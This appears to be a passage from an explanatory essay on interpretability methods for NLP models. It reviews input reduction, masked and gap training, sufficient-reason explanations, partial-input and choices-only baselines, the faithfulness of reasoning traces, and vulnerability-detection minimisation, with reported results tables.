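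Madsen and colleagues do much the same with RoBERTa on 16 datasets. They leave half of each training batch intact and mask a random share of the words in the other half, from none to all. They report no loss of accuracy on complete texts, although training took up to about twice as long and sometimes failed on two artificial datasets.

They also tested the models on texts in which every word is masked. Only the length is left, so unless length helps predict the label, a model can do no better than always guess the most common one. Normally trained models did worse than that, while models trained with masks did about as well. This is direct evidence that a standard classifier's prediction on an empty text can be arbitrary, which matters when interpreting any fragment that keeps its label down to the last word.

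Madsen and colleagues checked whether partly masked texts were in-distribution by comparing the networks' internal values on these texts with their values on randomly masked validation texts. Only the models trained with masks passed consistently. Passing means that the test found nothing unusual, since no statistical test can prove that an input is in-distribution.

With such a model, they masked the words ranked most important in stages and measured how much faster performance fell than when they masked random words. A score of zero means the ranking did no better than random, and higher scores are better.

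| Importance measure | SST-2 | bAbI-2 (artificial stories) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Beam search | 56.4 | 41.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Input times gradient | −3.7 | 19.7 |

Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of inputs between a neutral one and the real one. Input times gradient amounts to the shortcut that Feng and colleagues used, and on SST-2 it did slightly worse than picking words at random. This shows that we can't assume the shortcut works in a newer model. It doesn't contradict their finding that the shortcut deleted the same words as exact leave-one-out, because this test begins with the most important words.

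Leave-one-out had an advantage here because it scores words by masking them, and the test also masks words. Beam search even optimises the test score directly.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build the idea into a language model called Steerling-8B. The model is trained to restore masked tokens, so its training has included texts with gaps since pretraining. They set two conditions for a faithful importance score. It has "validity" if training covered the kind of change used to compute it, and "agreement" if it correctly predicts what happens when someone makes such a change. The developers chose these criteria for their own product, but the criteria separate two problems that are easy to confuse.

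Training with masks can provide validity, but it does not guarantee agreement. In the restaurant review, "excellent" and "superb" both score zero, so adding their scores predicts that masking both words will have no effect, but confidence falls by 0.45. Agreement does hold for leave-one-out if people only mask one word at a time, because each score is then the measured effect of masking that word.

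### Explanations found by searching

Once we define a good explanation by a score, a computer can search for the words that score best. Hase and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on six datasets, limiting each method to about 1,000 model runs per explanation. They averaged sufficiency over keeping 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words, and comprehensiveness over removing the same percentages. In a ten-word text, the smallest selection is one word.

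LIME, one of the best-known explanation methods, masks random words many times and fits a simple weighted sum to the model's responses. Random search tries random selections of words and keeps the one with the best score. Parallel local search, the paper's own method, starts from ten random selections and repeatedly makes small changes, keeping those that improve the score. The table gives results in percentage points for a normally trained BERT and for one trained on texts with gaps. In Evidence Inference, the model reads a long document to answer a query, and no words are ever removed from the query.

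| Dataset and method | Sufficiency, normal | Sufficiency, gap-trained | Comprehensiveness, normal | Comprehensiveness, gap-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 | 82.18 | 75.34 |
| SNLI, random search | −1.54 | 15.38 | 87.36 | 84.63 |
| SNLI, local search | −1.65 | 14.16 | 87.95 | 86.18 |
| Evidence Inference, LIME | −16.07 | −14.92 | 47.60 | 33.97 |
| Evidence Inference, random search | −17.05 | −12.69 | 42.81 | 26.48 |
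| Evidence Inference, local search | −20.76 | −20.33 | 56.31 | 38.71 |

Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 points, but LIME won more often than it lost on comprehensiveness. Only local search consistently did better than random search. A method's sufficiency ranking therefore depends a good deal on how hard it searches for a good score, whether or not it is based on any idea of how the model works.

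The search results look a lot like those of input reduction. On Evidence Inference, the normally trained BERT was on average about 21 points more confident in the words that local search selected than in the full document. Some of those selections may be sensible, since cutting irrelevant sentences from a long document can justifiably make a reader more confident. But the score would be just as good if the selections were meaningless fragments like "did", and Hase and colleagues' tests don't have people read the selections.

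On SNLI, the searches found selections that preserved all of a normal model's confidence, but for a gap-trained model even the best selections lost about 14 points on average. Hase and colleagues argue that unfamiliar texts make a good score easier to get, because a search can more easily find words that push confidence to one extreme. They recommend gap-trained models despite the worse scores, and consider it legitimate to search for the best score on these models. The SNLI result supports them, but the Evidence Inference score hardly changed, so gap training doesn't reliably remove fragments on which a model is more confident than on the full text.

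### The right label or no opinion?

With gap training, a model learns to predict the original label from a fragment, while with entropy fine-tuning it learns to be unsure. These goals conflict less often than they seem to, because a model trained on fragments with their original labels does best when its confidence matches how often each label goes with such a fragment. If a word appears equally often in entailments, contradictions and neutral pairs, the ideal confidence is a third for each label, which is also what entropy fine-tuning aims for.

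Gap training and entropy fine-tuning differ when a fragment is informative. Suppose 80% of the SNLI pairs in which only "sleeping" is left after deletion are contradictions. Gap training then trains the model toward a confidence of 0.8, while entropy fine-tuning still trains it toward one third.

Keeping the label on damaged texts is better for measuring importance, because a model that has learned to be unsure about every damaged text will lose confidence whenever words are missing, even unimportant ones. Any selection of words would then have poor sufficiency, and removing almost anything would look like removing evidence, because the scores would mostly reflect the model's response to damage.

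Keeping the label has drawbacks too. It trains a model to predict from whatever words remain, including annotation artefacts, so it could strengthen the model's tendency to label "sleeping" a contradiction regardless of the premise. It can also train a model to memorise which answer goes with a training paragraph, because several fragments of one question all have the same answer.

When a system answers questions from the public, by contrast, it's better for the model to have low confidence on an incomplete question, even when a guess would often be right. If someone leaves "Broncos" out of the Super Bowl question, a gap-trained model might choose one of the two sites because it has learned that this site is the usual answer.

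## What does a minimal input show about how a model decides?

The Document Reader gave the same answer to "did" as to the full question about Tesla. People could draw four conclusions from this, and they differ a lot in strength:

- The model answers "Colorado Springs experiments" when the question is "did".
- It doesn't need the other words to give that answer.
- It ignored the other words when it read the full question.
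- It hasn't learned to answer questions.

Anyone with a copy of the model can repeat the observation that it gives the same answer when the input is cut to "did". This shows that the model doesn't need the other words only in the narrow sense that deleting all of them leaves the answer unchanged. Replacing them with different words, or deleting only some of them, might change the answer.

A model that gives the same answer to a fragment as to the full question may still use the other words when they are there, much as people can recognise a friend by her voice on the phone but also use her face when they meet. One fragment is also very little evidence about whether the model has learned to answer questions, because that depends on how it handles thousands of them.

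### One review, three minimal inputs

Suppose a classifier reads reviews of three adjectives each. It adds a point for each word of praise, subtracts a point for each word of criticism, and ignores all other words. It labels the review positive if the total is at least two, and negative otherwise.

The review "warm, funny, clever" scores three. Deleting any one word leaves a score of two, so the label stays positive, but deleting a second word makes the label negative. The review therefore has three minimal inputs: "warm, funny", "warm, clever" and "funny, clever". Each is sufficient for the positive label, and no single word is necessary. Input reduction with a single candidate would return only one of the three, depending on how it breaks the tie.

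The classifier treats "clever" exactly like "warm" and "funny". The minimal input "warm, funny" omits it because the review had one more word of praise than a positive label requires. If we change "clever" to "boring" in the full review, the score falls to one and the label becomes negative. Someone who sees only the minimal input may wrongly think that the classifier ignored "clever".

### Stronger kinds of sufficiency

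A set of words can pass a harder test than deletion. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, call a set of features a sufficient reason if keeping them fixed preserves the predicted label. Only the label counts, so the confidence may fall, unlike in the sufficiency score. They distinguish three kinds by what happens to all the other features:

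- For a **baseline** sufficient reason, one fixed replacement fills the gaps, such as BERT's mask symbol.
- For a **probabilistic** one, random replacements fill the gaps, and the label has to stay the same with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number chosen in advance.
- For a **robust** one, the label has to survive every replacement in some permitted range.

In the review example, suppose the mask symbol scores zero and a random replacement is praise 20% of the time, criticism 20% of the time, and neutral otherwise.

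| Words kept | Label with mask symbols in the gaps | Random replacements that keep the label (%) | Survives every replacement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| warm, funny, clever | positive | 100 | yes |
| warm, funny | positive | 80 | no |
| warm | negative | 28 | no |

"Warm, funny" is a baseline sufficient reason, and a probabilistic one if we accept a probability of 80%. Only the complete review is robust.

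The best-known method for finding probabilistic sufficient reasons is *Anchors*, by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018). An anchor is a rule such as "the review contains 'warm' and 'funny'". Its precision is how often the label stays the same when the text is randomly altered but still satisfies the rule. The method estimates precision from samples, so its guarantee holds only with high probability. If we required 95% precision in the example, the only anchor would be the whole review.

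In a user study, people who saw anchors predicted a model's behaviour on new inputs more precisely, and with less effort, than people who saw linear explanations or none. The Alan Turing Institute warns in its overview of the technique that the sampling takes a lot of computation and that the search may find no suitable anchor if the required precision is too high.

Deletion is similar to baseline masking, so a definition based on baseline masking accepts "did" because the answer stays the same. A robust definition that allows any words in the gaps almost certainly rejects it, since one replacement that changes the answer is enough. For example, the gaps could hold the words of another question, such as "Who did Tesla get money from in 1899?", and a model that answers most SQuAD questions correctly would probably answer "Astor" instead.

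For anchors, the result depends on how the replacement words are chosen. Random words would mostly produce gibberish, and the Document Reader's response to gibberish is hard to predict. If the replacements resemble the original words, "did" might qualify as an anchor, because the model could give the same answer to "What did Edison spend Morgan's money on?" After all, the BERT model that Welbl and colleagues tested gave "San Mateo" as Robert Oppenheimer's new name. An anchor can therefore be precise because the model's answer stays the same when it should change.

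Even a "robust" explanation may hold only for small changes to the rest of the input. On images of handwritten digits, Bassan and colleagues tested whether a set of pixels preserved the label when each pixel outside the set could change by at most 0.12. About 97.5% of the sets that *Anchors* found passed this test, but only 16% preserved the label when the other pixels turned black. The robustness test didn't cover that case because blacking out a white pixel is a much larger change.

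### What the guarantees cost

Bassan and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks, finding the smallest sufficient reason with a fixed replacement is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every such problem in a manageable time as inputs grow. The probabilistic and robust versions belong to classes that computer scientists believe are harder still. With a fixed or random replacement, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set much closer in size to the smallest one than the whole text is, unless all NP problems have efficient solutions.

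These results concern the worst case. Practical methods look for small sets of words without guaranteeing that they are the smallest. Bassan and colleagues timed two of these methods on BERT classifiers. SIS is the method Carter and colleagues used on beer reviews. The last two columns of the table show how often the selected words were still sufficient under each replacement rule.

| Dataset and method | Seconds per text | Unfinished after 10 minutes (%) | Share of text kept (%) | Sufficient with mask symbols (%) | Sufficient with random words (%) |
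|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, Anchors | 22.4 | 20.1 | 1.1 | 39.6 | 89.1 |
| IMDB, SIS | 14.9 | 0 | 22.6 | 97.9 | 89.0 |
| SNLI, Anchors | 94.8 | 3.6 | 10.0 | 40.2 | 35.2 |
| SNLI, SIS | 23.1 | 0 | 12.7 | 49.3 | 44.8 |

On SNLI, a classifier that gave every damaged text the same label would keep the original label about a third of the time, whichever words remained, so the figures there are only slightly better than this baseline. Anchors may still meet their guarantee, because the test may have drawn its replacements differently from the search. But a guarantee for one replacement rule can't be assumed to hold for another.

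Bassan and colleagues propose training the model to select its own sufficient reason. The network gets a second output that gives each word a value between 0 and 1, and the words that reach a threshold form the sufficient reason. During training, the network makes a second prediction with all other words replaced. The training loss includes one penalty if that prediction differs from the first and another for selecting many words.

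At test time the selection takes about a thousandth of a second, and it was sufficient for more than 95% of texts under the rule used in training. Accuracy fell by less than a percentage point on both datasets. But the selections are long, covering 29 to 54% of the text. Because the same network selects the words and predicts the label from them, it might learn to encode the label in its choice of words. Such a leak may explain Carter and colleagues' image results. The method also explains a newly trained network, so it can't show why the Document Reader gave its answer to the question "did".

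### Could have ignored it, or did ignore it?

In earlier work on partial-input baselines, researchers also inferred that a model ignores words it can do without. To build such a baseline, they remove part of every example (on SNLI, usually the premise), train a new model on what is left, and test it on examples with the same part missing. Input reduction instead keeps the original model and gives it a fragment it wasn't trained on.

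On SNLI, an early model that saw only the hypothesis reached 67.0% accuracy, twice what guessing would get, and later hypothesis-only models based on BERT and RoBERTa reached about 70%. Given both the premise and the hypothesis, BERT reached 88% and RoBERTa 91%. A model can therefore get most answers right without reading the premise, and many people concluded that models trained on SNLI don't really compare the two sentences.

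Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested that conclusion in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They selected SNLI pairs that the hypothesis-only RoBERTa model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, since these were the most likely to contain artefacts. They rewrote each premise to change the correct label and kept the hypothesis the same. In one pair, the premise is that a girl walks an ox through a green field, and the hypothesis is that she is riding her ox in a desert. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, which changes the correct label from contradiction to entailment.

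A model that used only the hypothesis would repeat its old label and get nearly all of these pairs wrong. The ordinary RoBERTa model, trained on both sentences but not on the edited pairs, gave the new label in most cases. The table shows its percentage accuracy on 50 pairs for each kind of change.

| Label before the edit | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
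| Entailment | – | 76 | 76 |
| Neutral | 42 | – | 78 |
| Contradiction | 90 | 78 | – |

The average is 73%, which is good given that people didn't always agree on the new labels either. Agreement between the editor and a second annotator was 0.78 on a scale that corrects for chance, or the same label for about 85% of pairs. Word counting alone got only 16%, so the new vocabulary didn't reveal the new labels.

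The model was wrong more often than right on neutral pairs that became entailments, although Srikanth and Rudinger describe its accuracy as consistently above 70%. Perhaps hypotheses that people wrote as neutral have a recognisable style, and the model relies on it too much. So the model used the premise in many, but not all, of the cases where it could have ignored it.

The results were much the same in a second dataset, where a third sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. "Blackout curtains cover the windows" weakens the claim that a concert takes place at night, but strengthens the claim that it takes place during the day. RoBERTa changed its label correctly for about three quarters of these edits. In a few cases it stayed highly confident in the old label, which was now wrong.

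These experiments edited the premise and used RoBERTa, a stronger model than BiMPM, while input reduction cuts words from the hypothesis. So we can't tell from them whether BiMPM used the other words in the hypothesis that was reduced to "dancing". But they show that a model's correct answer from part of an input is poor evidence that it ignores the rest.

### What a failing baseline can hide

If a partial-input baseline fails, it is tempting to conclude that the dataset has no shortcuts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) show in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* why this is wrong. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, with the following meanings:

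| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| Premise has C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| Premise has E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so one code word alone doesn't help predict the label. A model that sees both code words can get every label right without understanding the sentences, and neither a premise-only nor a hypothesis-only baseline would reveal this.

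Real data contain weaker patterns of this kind. A hypothesis-only BERT model got 70.1% of SNLI right. Its accuracy rose to 74.6% when the last noun of the premise was added to its input, which amounts to solving 15% of the pairs it had got wrong. In one of these pairs, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added noun is "camera". The model predicted entailment from the hypothesis alone, but correctly predicted contradiction when "camera" was added. In similar training examples, the premise has children smiling at a camera and the hypothesis has them crying.

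They call this an artefact because the noun looks useless to people, though a person might well guess that a boy in front of a camera is smiling. Artefact or not, this matters for reduced inputs because BiMPM receives each fragment with the complete premise, so it can use patterns that connect one word of the hypothesis with one word of the premise. Testing a baseline on only one of the sentences can't rule this out.

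### Multiple choice without the question

Large language models can pass a similar test without retraining. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models the answer options, but not the questions, from three multiple-choice benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (57 subjects) and HellaSwag (everyday situations). Each prompt included 5 to 25 solved examples. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer letter would have. LLaMA-2 70B got 58.5% right on HellaSwag, where guessing gets about 25%.

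In HellaSwag, people wrote the correct options and a model wrote the wrong ones, so the style can reveal the answer. Balepur and colleagues also tested three broader explanations.

To check whether the models had memorised the answers, the researchers showed them each question with four blank or identical options, or with no options. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well, and the models almost never beat the baseline. This rules out simple memorisation of the letters, but a model might still recognise a familiar set of options.

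The models might instead pick up cues in individual options. They usually did worse on ARC and MMLU when they judged each option separately than when they saw all four together, so comparing the options must help. On HellaSwag, two of the three models in this test did better with separate options.

Finally, models might infer the missing question from the options. The researchers asked models to write a question that fitted the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this worked about as well as answering directly. In 43 of 50 inspected cases where LLaMA-2 reached the right answer this way, one of the options answered the new question, and 42% of those questions had the same meaning as the original. But the two methods often got different items right, so guessing the question can't fully explain how models answer without seeing it.

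None of this shows what the models do when they have the question. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) investigated this with 820 questions, drawn from six existing datasets and arranged in pairs. Both questions in a pair have the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", but different correct answers, so a model that ignores the question can't get more than half of them right.

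Twelve models ranked by accuracy fell in nearly the same order on the original questions and on the pairs. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.88 or 0.91 depending on the prompt. This means that only three or four of the 66 comparisons between two models came out differently.

Balepur and Rudinger conclude that no model's rank was due mainly to the options. That seems right, but the ranking would also stay the same if all the models relied on the options to the same extent. A more direct measure of whether a model uses the question is how far its accuracy on the pairs exceeds 50%.

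### What reasoning traces add

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which might show how they choose an answer without seeing the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 models on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and Super GPQA, a graduate-level benchmark. Given only the answer options, all 12 scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC. Models released since then may do better.

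Reasoning improved accuracy in 25 or 27 of 36 combinations (the paper gives both numbers) when models saw the complete question, but in only 15 when they saw just the answer options. Making the models reason for longer hardly helped in the options-only case.

The researchers then classified 180 traces for ARC from three of the models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3 235B. Some contained shallow tricks, such as choosing 1.5 because it looked like the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, eliminated false statements, looked for patterns or tried to work out the question. Given oil, coal, trees and aluminium, one model guessed that the question asked for a renewable resource and chose trees. Guessed questions matched the original in 83% of cases when the model's answer was right and 9% when it was wrong.

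On ARC, shallow tricks were the only strategy with a statistically significant link to wrong answers, and on MMLU no strategy had one. Shallow tricks sometimes worked, though. Gemini was asked whether a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle best demonstrates an exothermic reaction. It correctly picked the engine because that was the only object not found in a kitchen. The trick stopped working after the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove.

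All this depends on whether the traces reflect how the models reached their answers. The paper reports three checks:

- Models usually gave the same answer with reasoning as without it.
- GPT-5 could tell from a trace which option the model had chosen more than 90% of the time.
- The researchers altered 42 questions, for example by listing the correct option twice or replacing an option with "banana". The models always either mentioned the change or switched to another answer.

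These checks would catch a trace that had nothing to do with the answer. They wouldn't catch a plausible justification for a choice made on other grounds, because such a justification also supports the answer and leaves it unchanged. A trace might also include an obvious cue, such as a banana among scientific statements, but omit a subtle habit, such as preferring the longest option. Balepur and colleagues themselves treat the traces as "soft evidence". The gas stove test is better evidence because it changed the cue that the trace described, and the success disappeared.

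The prompt also told the models to use any strategy necessary. Their accuracy therefore measures how well they can guess when asked to, and a model that guesses well without the question may still base its answer on the question when the prompt includes it.

### Checking a fragment for a real flaw

People can argue about the right answer to a fragment like "did" or "dancing", but computer code allows a stricter test. In *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020) shortened programs that a neural network had correctly flagged as vulnerable, then checked whether each shortened program still contained the flaw.

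They used delta debugging, which Alfageeh and colleagues later used to shorten prompts. Each shorter version had to compile, so that the network was not given random code, and had to contain either the original flaw or no flaw. An analysis program called Infer checked for the flaw. When Infer's result for the original program did not match the known flaw, the researchers compared lines of code instead.

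In one program, a loop copies 11 characters into a space reserved for 10, which overwrites other memory. The network correctly flagged the program. The reduction removed the instruction that does the copying, but the network still flagged the program.

Recall is the share of vulnerable programs that a network detects. Suneja and colleagues define signal-aware recall, which counts a detection only if the program's minimal version still has the flaw. They tested three types of network on two artificial datasets and one from real projects on GitHub. The last column shows signal-aware recall divided by recall.

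| Dataset | Recall (%) | Signal-aware recall (%) | Detected programs that keep the flaw (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI (artificial) | 95.4–99.7 | 58.4–62.7 | 61–63 |
| Juliet (artificial) | 98.6–99.9 | 76.0–77.0 | 77 |
| GitHub | 54.9–69.8 | 46.2–60.8 | 84–87 |

In well over a third of the minimal programs, the networks that scored almost perfectly on s-bAbI reported a flaw that was no longer there. The minimal programs from GitHub kept the flaw more often, but this doesn't show that the networks understood the code, because their overall accuracy there was only 57 to 60%. The shortened programs also had to compile, which limited the reduction. On average it removed 39 to 46% of a program, and some programs couldn't be shortened at all.

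When the minimal program lacks the flaw, Suneja and colleagues conclude that the network relies on irrelevant features. The network does respond to such features in the fragment, but it could be adding up evidence from the flaw and from other parts of the program, as the review classifier did with its three adjectives, and still give the same verdict when only the other parts remain. Conversely, a minimal program may keep the flaw only because it wouldn't compile without that line.

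They call their measure an upper limit on how well a network captures the real flaws, because an even shorter program might have lost the flaw too. The measure is also biased in the other direction, because the search, like input reduction, can pick out rare false alarms.

Repairing the flaw in the complete program would be more informative. If the network then stops flagging the program, its warning must have depended on the flaw or on something else the repair changed. The GitHub dataset already contains functions before and after repair, and the low accuracy on it suggests that the networks often fail to distinguish the two versions.

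### Testing a single prediction

The same idea works for one question and one fragment. The Document Reader reduced "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl ?" to "did practice Super ?" and still answered "Stanford University". Someone who wants to know what this means can run six tests, recording the answer and its confidence each time:

1. **Random fragments.** There are 210 ways to keep four of the ten words, so the model can try all of them, along with an empty question.
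2. **Other minimal inputs.** A ten-word question is short enough to test every shorter fragment and list each one that keeps the answer but loses it if any more words go. For longer texts, beam search finds at least some of them.
3. **Another replacement rule.** Instead of closing the gaps, fill them with a symbol for unknown words, or with plausible words.
4. **Other seeds.** Train the model again from several random starting points and give each copy the same fragment. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial model.
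5. **Removal.** Delete the fragment from the question and keep the rest: "Where the Broncos for the Bowl".
6. **An edit.** In the full question, change "Broncos" to "Panthers". The correct answer is now the San Jose State practice facility.

| Test | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Random fragments | most keep the answer | the exact words hardly matter, and the paragraph may be enough |
| | few keep it | these four words have a special effect on the model |
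| Other minimal inputs | all share a word | the model loses the answer whenever that word is deleted |
| | no word is in all of them | no single word is necessary, and one fragment shouldn't stand as "the" reason |
| Another replacement rule | answer stays | the result doesn't depend on closing the gaps |
| | answer changes | the fragment is sufficient only under deletion |
| Other seeds | most copies agree | the cause lies in the data or the design of the model |
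| | most disagree | the fragment describes one copy of the model |
| Removal | answer stays | the fragment is sufficient but not necessary |
| | answer changes | the model needs at least part of the fragment |
| Edit | answer becomes San Jose State | the model uses the team's name |
| | answer stays Stanford | the model ignores the difference between these teams |

Only the edit directly tests whether the model ignored the deleted word, and even a correct new answer would not prove that the model relied on "Broncos" in the original question. Stanford could be the model's default answer for this paragraph, which it changes only when it sees "Panthers". The model would then be reading the team's name, but "Broncos" would have added nothing to the original answer, which would also explain why deleting it did not change the answer.

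If the edit leads to some third answer, the model responded to the change but didn't process it correctly. If a second edit that shouldn't matter, such as replacing "practice" with "train", also changes the answer, the model may just be unstable.

Each test of a large language model needs several runs, because its answers can vary between runs. The test should also allow a clarifying question about which team the person means. That would be the best response to "did practice Super ?" but a mistake for the edited question, which is complete.

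Editing one question shows only how the model handles that question. To find out whether the model has learned the task, someone would have to make such edits to a few hundred questions and count the correct answers, as Srikanth and Rudinger did with 300 pairs from SNLI.
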